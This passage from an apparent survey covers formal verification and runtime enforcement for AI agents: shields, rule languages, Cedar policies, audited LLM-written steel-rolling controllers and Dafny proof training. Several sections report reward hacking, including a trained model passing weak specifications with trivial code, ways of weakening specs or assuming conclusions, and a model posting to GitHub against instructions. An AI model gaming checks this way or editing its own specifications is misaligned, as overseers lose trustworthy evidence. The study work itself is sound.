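Shielding also requires the agent to start in the winning region. A shield that corrects actions must stay in place after training, because the agent may never have learned to avoid unsafe actions itself.

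The shield may block actions that would have been safe. Opening the valve at 95 litres might be harmless if someone is running a bath, but the shield has to assume that no water is flowing out. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield forbids only actions that could lead to a violation according to the model. A more detailed model could permit more actions, but it takes more work to build and analyse, and even the water tank produces a game with 602 states.

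A proof about a whole program covers every decision the program makes, whereas the proof for a shield covers only the shield and the model. Shielding therefore suits policies that nobody can verify, including large neural networks. In principle, the policy could be a language model.

In practice, the abstract model is hard to build. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that shielding requires knowing how actions affect safety, and that this isn't known in the environments of language-model agents. Their argument is convincing for an agent that can run any command or send any email, since nobody can list all the consequences, but less so for a single well-understood tool. For example, a payment reduces the balance by a known amount, so a shield could keep an account above a minimum even if the agent's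 other tools were unpredictable.

Bensalem and colleagues also argue that no single check can cover everything, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. Software can compare a plan with the user's instructions before the agent acts, but it can check the state of the world only when the agent is about to act, and the action itself only while it is happening. They propose a separate layer for each stage and attach a probability to each guarantee. If three guarantees each hold with a probability of at least 99 percent, all three hold together with a probability of at least 97 percent, however the failures are related. They acknowledge that estimating such probabilities from agents' records is still an open problem.

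### AgentSpec: a rule language for agents

With AgentSpec, developers write separate rules for particular events and need no model of the environment. Each rule has three parts. The trigger is the event that activates the rule, such as a planned transfer. The check is a condition, such as "the recipient is not a family member", which a short function evaluates as true or false. The enforcement is what happens if the condition is true.

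AgentSpec runs inside LangChain, a framework for building agents, and applies its rules before each action, after each result and when the agent finishes. To enforce a rule, it can stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a predefined action, or tell the language model to reconsider. The last option returns the decision to the model, so it guarantees only that the model gets another chance to decide.

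Wang and colleagues first tested rules they had written by hand. They gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, and the agent tried to run code for 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79 percent. The paper claims more than 90 percent, which is the rate without two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the requested flaw. The researchers inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 of them harmless and let them run. The rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs in the category for side-channel vulnerabilities, which leak information indirectly.

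A simulated household robot followed hazardous instructions in up to 79 percent of cases, depending on the type of hazard. With the rules, this fell to zero for all ten types. One rule, which covered 96 risky scenarios, stops the robot from pouring a liquid unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. The robot's success rate on safe tasks also fell, from 58.6 to 54.3 percent.

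In a driving simulator, rules from an earlier project prevented violations in all eight scenarios tested. These results show that fixed rules can block hazards described in advance. They are weaker evidence about new hazards, because the researchers wrote the rules for the coding agent and the robot from descriptions of the risks in the benchmarks.

Checking the conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for an agent's whole run. The main drawbacks are the work of writing the rules, the harmless actions they block, and the time users spend answering questions.

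### Errors in rules that a model writes

A language model can write some of the rules. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 a description of each agent, some example rules and, for two of the agents, examples of risky cases. The rules o1 wrote caught 87.26 percent of the risky code in new cases and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios.

The result for the household robot is unclear. The paper gives the rules' precision (the share of blocked cases that were really risky) as 95.56 percent and their recall (the share of risky cases that the rules blocked) as 70.96 percent. Elsewhere, though, it gives 95.56 percent as the share of risky cases blocked. The rules therefore missed either about 29 percent of the hazards or about 4 percent.

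The individual errors are more informative. Some rules were too narrow:

- A rule to protect critical configuration files covered only the files named in the examples.
- A rule about lighted candles didn't check whether the robot was holding one.
- A speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane.

Other rules were too broad. When told to prevent unsafe pouring, the model banned all pouring, including watering plants. Its rule against collisions made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within 5 metres, whereas the hand-written rule adjusted the car's following distance and other settings. In each case, the software would enforce the rule exactly as written, so the model made the mistake when it translated the instruction into a condition.

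### From written instructions to Cedar policies

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, try to catch such mistakes before a rule takes effect. Their system translates an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents into Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for rules about who may do what. It works in four steps:

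1. Ordinary code turns the tool descriptions into a Cedar schema, which lists the actions and fields that rules may refer to.
2. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, drafts the rules.
3. Cedar's own tools check the draft for syntax errors, unknown fields, contradictions and rules that can never have any effect. The model gets up to three further attempts to fix these problems.
4. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether the rules match the original text.

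When the agent runs, a policy engine outside the model checks every tool call against the finished rules. If the engine fails, it blocks the call.

The paper calls the resulting policies "formally verified", but the formal checks can't show that a rule means the same as the sentence it came from. If the written policy set a payment limit of $500, a rule with a limit of $5,000 would still pass every check. Only the second language model might catch the error, and its judgement is not a proof. The system therefore gives strong assurance that software will apply the rules as encoded, but much weaker assurance that the rules match the written policy.

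Mondl and colleagues tested the system on MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents read and change simulated medical records. Other researchers had already produced a written policy of 88 rules for it and coded 23 of them by hand. Mondl and colleagues translated the policy and replayed recorded runs through the Cedar rules. The table shows the runs in which the agent used the benchmark's original tools:

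| Tasks | Runs blocked | Blocked among runs that tried to change a record |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91 of 300 | 89 of 89 |
| Designed to provoke violations | 36 of 50 | 34 of 34 |

The paper interprets the high block rates as evidence that the Cedar rules cover more of the policy than the 23 hand-coded ones. They probably do, but the Cedar rules blocked every run with an attempted change, whether the task was ordinary or adversarial. A one-line policy that forbade all changes would have blocked these runs too, so the test measures only how often the rules intervene, not whether they do so in the right cases.

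Two of the most frequently triggered rules, which each blocked 416 calls across the experiments, require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before changing a record. A live agent could respond to a refusal by asking for confirmation, but an agent in a recording can't, so the replay may exaggerate how much work the rules would prevent. To find out, researchers would have to run live agents under the policy and count both the violations and the completed tasks.

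The experiment also involved more than translating text. The written policy lacked some of the hand-coded system's rules, so Mondl and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 add them from that system's code.

Cedar doesn't keep a record of earlier calls, so a rule such as "check for allergies before prescribing" works only if other software supplies the relevant history with each request. The rules also apply only to tool calls, so they can't stop an agent from giving a user wrong information in conversation. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may switch off a policy altogether if it blocks too much useful work.

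### Rules that depend on the model's cooperation

Many products also have rules that no outside software enforces. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviews the public documentation of 21 production agent systems up to April 2026 and finds 14 policy layers, 5 of which rely on the model's compliance. Examples are CLAUDE.md, the file in which users of Claude Code write instructions, and the rules files of Cursor, a code editor with an agent.

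Rules in the prompt can still influence what an agent does, but they don't prevent an action the way a check before execution does. The study of instruction files in coding projects found that agents follow some instructions consistently and others almost never. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an internal model had posted to public GitHub against its instructions.

One product can have several layers of enforcement, so the count of 5 in 14 doesn't mean that a third of these products lack it. Claude Code, for example, also has a list of blocked commands, which software enforces, and hooks, which let developers run their own checks. The documentation may also omit some internal safeguards.

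Rules written by ordinary users tend to have the weakest enforcement. Wang, Li and Tian found that end users mostly write plain-language rules that rely on the model to follow them, while rules for policy engines usually come from developers and administrators. Asking the user to approve each action requires no special language, and 15 of the 21 systems do this in some form. But a single request to reorganise part of a program can produce dozens of approval prompts, and people who see that many may stop reading them. In the payment example, a user who clicks "yes" without looking at the name will approve the transfer to the wrong Bob.

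Wang, Li and Tian suggest letting users write rules in plain language and having software translate them into a form that a policy engine can enforce. The user would then have to confirm that the translation is right, possibly without being able to read it. It could help to show the user what the rule does in particular cases, such as a $600 payment to a family member or a $20 payment to a stranger.

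## Control programs written by a language model and then verified

Under the rules in the last section, a model still chose each action and software decided whether to allow it. A language model can also write the whole policy in advance, as a program that chooses every action without consulting the model again. As long as the program stays fixed and runs in an ordinary interpreter, it is a programmatic policy like those of NDPS and VIPER, and people can prove properties of it in the same way.

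### One rule as prose and as a program

In hot rolling, a mill squeezes a heated steel slab between rollers several times until it is thin enough. Each squeeze is called a pass. If the slab ends up thinner than its target, nobody can make it thicker again. Suppose a language model writes this plan:

"On each pass, remove 80 percent of the most that the mill can remove. When the slab is close to its target thickness, remove only what is left."

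The model could also write the rule as two lines of Python:

```
remaining = thickness - target
reduction = min(0.8 * limit, remaining)
```

The rule is a simplified version of one that Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues wrote by hand in *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) to compare with a language model's controllers. With a limit of 30 mm, the program takes a slab from 100 mm to 76, 52, 28 and finally its target of 10 mm.

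We can prove that the program never makes the slab thinner than its target. The reduction is the smaller of two numbers, so it can't exceed `remaining`. The new thickness is therefore at least thickness − remaining, which equals the target. This holds for every slab that starts at or above its target, provided the mill removes the amount the program commands. The proof doesn't depend on who wrote the two lines.

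An agent that follows the prose plan could fail at 28 mm. If the model doesn't treat 28 mm as "close" to 10 mm, it removes 24 mm and leaves a 4 mm slab. The model could fix this by writing the exact formula in its plan, but a proof would then have to show that the model always outputs the number the formula gives, whatever else is in its prompt. The model might miscalculate, or it might respond to a note that the order is late, which can't affect the Python function `min` because the note isn't part of its input.

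Writing the plan as code doesn't help with verification if a language model interprets the code, because a proof about a program covers only what a real interpreter does with it. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have language models, which they call "approximate interpreters", read the source code of other players' policies in a game and write a policy in response.

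### From robot code to a search over programs

Siboni and colleagues place their work in a line of research that began with Code as Policies (2023), in which a language model wrote a robot's control code directly. FunSearch (2024) combined a language model with an evolutionary algorithm to discover mathematical functions, using about a million evaluations. AlphaEvolve (2025) evolved whole algorithms. NDPS also searched for programs, but it used hand-designed rules, rather than a language model, to propose new candidates.

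Some of this work doesn't produce a policy that people can verify as a program. Eureka (2024) used a similar search to write reward functions. According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, Eureka trains a policy with each candidate reward and modifies the reward that worked best. The reward code affects the robot only through training, so a proof about that code wouldn't show how the trained policy behaves.

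### Searching for a steel-rolling controller

For each pass in the steel study, the controller chooses how much thickness to remove, how fast to roll, and how long to wait between passes. It has to reach a target thickness, temperature and grain size (the size of the crystals in the steel) in as few passes as possible. Each controller is a Python function that receives slab measurements and a "mask", a list of the physically possible actions.

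Siboni and colleagues ran 52 searches totaling 730 iterations, nearly all with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each iteration, the model proposes three strategies in prose, picks one and writes it as Python. A physics simulator then runs the controller in eight scenarios and returns detailed scores, which the model uses to improve the next version. Only the Python controls the mill, and it may not match the prose strategy.

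The best controller scored 55.5 in these eight scenarios, compared with 41.0 for the hand-written baseline. In 81 scenarios that the search hadn't used, it scored 60.9 and the baseline scored 46.7. However, the baseline is deliberately simple. It always waits 10 seconds between passes and ignores grain size, so a more careful design could probably narrow the gap. Gemini also had help from its prompt, which included the source code of the environment and the reward, as well as knowledge about rolling steel. Only one of the 52 runs found a controller this good.

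### What the audit proved and what it only tested

The researchers audited 174 controllers automatically. Of these, 18 came from the run that produced the best controller and 156 from a separate set of 15 searches, so the audit doesn't cover everything that the 52 runs produced. It has five layers:

1. Static checks examine the code without running it. They look for problems such as access to files or division by a number that could be zero.
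2. Interval analysis works out the range of each variable. If the thickness is between 5 and 110 mm and the target between 5 and 15 mm, the difference lies between −10 and 105 mm.
3. A catalogue specifies 11 properties that a controller should have.
4. Z3, a widely used solver, tries to prove or disprove the properties for all inputs in the stated ranges.
5. Property tests run the controller on 200 random inputs and 7 special cases, and check the properties that Z3 couldn't settle.

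Checking some properties requires comparing two situations. For example, to check that a controller never rolls faster when the force is higher, the audit gives Z3 two copies of the program with the same inputs except for the force.

The table shows the results for ten of the properties. The audit checked the eleventh, that the same input always produces the same output, only by testing, and found no failures.

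| Property | Proved | Disproved by Z3 | Left to tests | Failed a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never rolls below the target thickness | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never exceeds the mill's limit on reduction | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reduction is never negative | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thicker slab, larger reduction | 0 | 0 | 174 | 13 |
| Smaller grains, longer wait | 98 | 0 | 76 | 0 |
| Higher force, lower speed | 45 | 2 | 127 | 0 |
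| Reduction responds to thickness | 0 | 0 | 174 | 0 |
| Wait responds to temperature or grain size | 0 | 0 | 174 | 26 |
| Speed responds to force or temperature | 0 | 0 | 174 | 92 |
| Small input changes cause no sudden jumps | 0 | 0 | 174 | 2 |

The first three rows are the safety properties, and the paper emphasises that Z3 proved them for every controller. But these proofs seem to be mostly about the mask, which permits a reduction only if it is within the mill's limit and leaves the slab at or above its target. Z3 proved that any action the mask permits is safe. It couldn't analyse how any of the 174 programs chooses its reduction, because they all use the mask in ways that the audit can't translate. The simulation software enforces the mask at run time, before each pass, so the safety properties would hold even for a controller that chose reductions at random.

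The 98 proofs about waiting and the 45 about speed are better evidence that people can verify what a language model wrote, because Z3 analyzed the program's own calculations.

The best controller shows how much weaker the tests are. It passed all of them, which together used 207 inputs and included a check that a thicker slab gets a larger reduction. Yet with a target of 5 mm, it requests a 2.0 mm reduction for a 7.00 mm slab and only 0.7 mm for a 7.05 mm slab.

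An earlier version of the audit had "proved" this property for 63 controllers, including the best one. When the translation software reached a line it couldn't handle, it kept the variable's old value, so Z3 was checking a controller that always requests a reduction of 0. Another mistake made Z3 compare a fixed formula with itself, which "proved" the property about waiting for all 174 controllers instead of 98. Even a correct solver can prove the wrong thing if other software translates the program incorrectly. Siboni and colleagues found and fixed both errors before reporting their results.

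The remaining proofs also apply only when the program finishes normally. The audit relies on tests to find crashes.

### A controller that overloads the mill and one that stops rolling

In the 81 scenarios, the best controller broke the limits on force or torque (the twisting load on the rollers) 13 times, and the baseline broke them 4 times. The reward penalizes these violations but doesn't prevent them. No proof rules them out either, because the 11 properties concern the controller's commands, and the force also depends on how the steel responds. To prove a limit on force, researchers would have to model the steel and the mill, as Bastani and colleagues modeled the ball in toy Pong.

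The same controller also got stuck in 5 of 42 scenarios with unfamiliar conditions. In one, it had to roll a slab from 100 mm to 2 mm:

1. The slab reaches 5.400015 mm, so 3.400015 mm remain.
2. The mask works in steps of 0.1 mm, so the largest reduction it permits is 3.4 mm.
3. The controller makes its final pass only if the remaining amount is no more than the permitted maximum. It misses this condition by 0.000015 mm.
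4. It falls back on a rule for gentle rolling and requests about a tenth of the thickness, or 0.5 mm.
5. The simulated mill ignores requests below 1 mm, so the slab stays the same and the controller repeats the request until time runs out.

This is consistent with the proofs, because a slab that stays at 5.4 mm never falls below its target and never receives a reduction that is too large or negative. The three safety properties prohibit these errors but don't require the controller to finish. The reward favours finishing, but the eight scenarios that guided the search never triggered the fault.

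The proofs also assume a target between 5 and 15 mm, so they don't cover a target of 2 mm. But the fault exists within that range too. The 0.7 mm request for a 7.05 mm slab is also below 1 mm, so the mill would ignore it.

Siboni and colleagues suggest adding a progress property, which requires the controller to request at least 1 mm whenever at least 1 mm remains and the mask permits a 1 mm pass. This would have exposed the fault. It still wouldn't guarantee that the controller finishes on time, because a run ends after 25 passes, which at 1 mm each would remove only a quarter of a 100 mm slab.

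Simulating each job with four different controllers and keeping the best outcome improved the results. The four controllers from the best run completed 41 of the 42 unfamiliar scenarios, compared with 37 for the best single controller and 40 for the baseline. This method depends on the simulator, whose accuracy the audit doesn't check. The whole study took place in simulation, with one industrial process and essentially one language model, and it didn't compare the controllers with neural policies.

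### When a program satisfies a specification that is too weak

Siboni and colleagues wrote their specifications by hand, and Gemini was not rewarded for passing the audit. When training does reward a model for passing verification, gaps in the specification matter more.

In a master's thesis at MIT, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs in Dafny. In this language, a specification accompanies the code, and a verifier tries to prove that the code satisfies it. The model received a full reward for a verified program and a partial reward for one that compiled but didn't verify. Its average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

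Tan then read the model's answers to five of these problems and found that some had passed verification without the model working out a solution. One problem, about packing cowbells into boxes, had a specification that only required the result to be at least 0, and the model's entire solution was `result := 0`. Another was to calculate the remaining area of a farm. Its specification contained a function that calculates that area, and the model just called the function.

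The cowbell program is wrong, so anyone who relied on the proof would get wrong answers. The farm program gives the area that the specification asks for, but the model didn't have to work out how to calculate it, so the problem is useless as training. The thesis examines only five problems, so it can't show how much of the increase in reward came from either shortcut.

Tan next used Claude Opus 4.5 to filter out problems with weak or revealing specifications, which left 1,149 of 2,334. Training on these raised the reward from 0.003 to a peak of 0.247, before it fell to 0.097. The lower rewards are consistent with fewer shortcuts, but the new set also drew on more sources and required a different output format. A larger model that could revise its program after seeing the verifier's messages went from solving 5.4 percent of problems within four attempts to solving 31.1 percent. The thesis's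 abstract gives the starting figure as 9.7 percent, but that appears to be the smaller model's final reward of 0.097.

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, call a specification weak if two programs can both satisfy it and still give different outputs for the same valid input. They found that 3,323 of 3,910 verified Dafny methods, or 85 percent, had weak specifications. For each one, they supply a second verified program and an input for which its output differs from the original's. One method calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder. If the ladder's only rung is at height 463 and each step can be at most 1, the original program returns 462, but a program that always returns 0 also satisfies the specification.

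Some specifications are weak on purpose. If any route to a destination will do, the specification should accept more than one. The steel properties are also meant to permit many controllers. The 85 percent therefore measures how often a specification leaves the output open, not how often this would cause harm. A weak specification can still cause harm in real systems. Silva and colleagues cite an experiment on IronFleet, a verified distributed system, in which researchers disabled the code that stops it from carrying out the same request twice, and the system still passed verification.

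A language model that also writes the specification can get it wrong. In *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies* (2025), a model writes both a specification for a robot's task and the code to carry it out, and a solver checks that they agree. If the model misunderstands the task, the two can agree and both be wrong. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3 Codex had to specify that the numbers in each pair share no common factor, but it wrote only that they must not both be even, which accepts 3 and 6. *ExVerus* (2026) reports that many machine-generated verification tasks had conditions that were always true.

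A model that can edit the specification can pass even more easily. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists three tricks: weakening what the program must guarantee, excluding difficult inputs, and telling the verifier to assume what it should prove. Its reward scheme removes the incentive by never scoring these above an honest failure. A verified program with the original specification earns between 2 and 3 points, and an honest partial proof earns between 0 and 1. A program with an altered specification earns at most 0, and one that assumes its conclusion earns at most −2.

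The proof also has to cover the code that will run. In one task, an agent had to fix a bug in a real Python project and also write and prove a separate program that models the behaviour the fix requires. The verifier did not examine the fix itself. In the setup that produced the most working fixes, the best results after training were 88.1 percent for verifying the separate program and 72.5 percent for passing the project's hidden tests with the fix.

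### Checking the language model itself

In very small tasks, researchers can skip the program and verify the language model's own choices. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, did this for policies without memory, where the model sees only the current state and not what happened before. They fix the random seed so that the same prompt always gets the same reply. Their tool then works as follows:

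1. It describes the starting state in a prompt and asks the model for an action.
2. A formal model of the environment supplies every state that could follow this action, with its probability.
3. The tool repeats this for each new state until it finds no more.
4. Storm, a program for analysing such systems, calculates the probability that the policy ever reaches a bad state.

This saves work because the tool skips states that the policy can never reach. Storm calculates the probability from all reachable states, whereas a simulation could only estimate it.

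They tested five small open-weight models on three tasks and compared them with policies trained by reinforcement learning:

| Task | Bad outcome | Reachable states | Probability with language models | Probability with trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Runs out of fuel | 6 to 11 | 0 for two models, 1 for three | 0 |
| Frozen Lake | Falls into water | 4 to 17 | 0 for one, 0.96 to 0.98 for four | 0.18 |
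| Stock market | Goes bankrupt | 48 to 691 | 0 for three, 0.15 for one, one unfinished | 0 |

In Frozen Lake, an agent starts in the top left corner of a slippery grid and has to reach the opposite corner without falling into a hole. Mistral was the only language model that never fell in, but it reached just four states, too few to get to the goal. Because the agent sometimes slips sideways, any direction except up could have taken it out of the top row. Mistral must therefore have answered "up" every time and slid back and forth along the top edge, staying safe without making progress, as the steel controller did.

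The results are exact, but they apply only to one model with one prompt format and one seed. Researchers could add a prose plan to every prompt and verify the model's behaviour in the same way, but they would learn only what this model does with this plan in these states. A different prompt would need a new check. The proof about the two lines of Python is much more general because it covers infinitely many thicknesses.

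Checking is already slow at this scale. A small DeepSeek model that reasons before answering took more than four hours to check on Frozen Lake, which has 17 states, and exceeded the five-hour limit on the stock market task. Giving the model a memory of earlier steps would make checking much slower, because the tool would need a separate prompt for every possible history. A step in Frozen Lake can have three outcomes, so there could be up to 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, histories after 20 steps. At one query a second, checking them all would take about 110 years.

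Another difficulty is that a coding agent reads open-ended text, such as error messages, web pages and user requests. Nobody can list all of these in advance or write a formal model of what might come next. Fixed seeds are a smaller obstacle, because a similar method could in principle handle random replies. It would need the probability of each reply, though, which the software that ran these models didn't provide.

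In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), a language model writes the weights of a tiny neural network, which then acts without querying the language model. Because these networks run almost instantly, Storm could check policies in environments with up to 16,496 states. All 18 networks in the main experiment achieved the best possible probability of success. They are much harder to read than the Python controllers, but verification was still practical because each policy was small and no longer changed.

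### When the model may rewrite the program

A proof applies to one version of a program. If a language model can revise the program during a task, each new version needs a new proof, even if the change looks like an improvement.

In one of Gross's experiments, a simulated taxi had to complete two jobs and never carry a passenger with fewer than 4 units of fuel. The first network satisfied this requirement with probability 1. The language model then edited the network to correct its actions in states where they weren't optimal. The share of optimal actions rose from 37.9 to 98.4 percent, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. After Storm reported the failure, a further edit restored the probability to 1.

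A change in the task can also make an old proof irrelevant. Gross took six networks that completed two taxi jobs with certainty and tested them on a version of the task with three jobs. Four of them always completed the third job and two never did.

Repeating the proof can be quick. The steel audit takes about 0.05 seconds per controller, so software could run it on every revision before the mill uses it. Other evidence is harder to renew. An engineer who understood the old version has to read the new one, and months of safe operation with the old program give little evidence about its replacement.

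The checks also have to be outside the model's control. Otherwise, the model could weaken the specification or run unverified code.

Switching programs partway through a task can be unsafe even if both programs have been verified, because a proof usually assumes something about the starting state. Suppose one program is proven to keep a vehicle at least 5 metres from any obstacle, and its replacement is proven to do the same if it takes over at 8 metres or more. If the switch happens at 6 metres, neither proof covers what follows. The software that installs the new program therefore has to check the vehicle's current position as well as the proof, and keep the old program running until the new one can safely take over.
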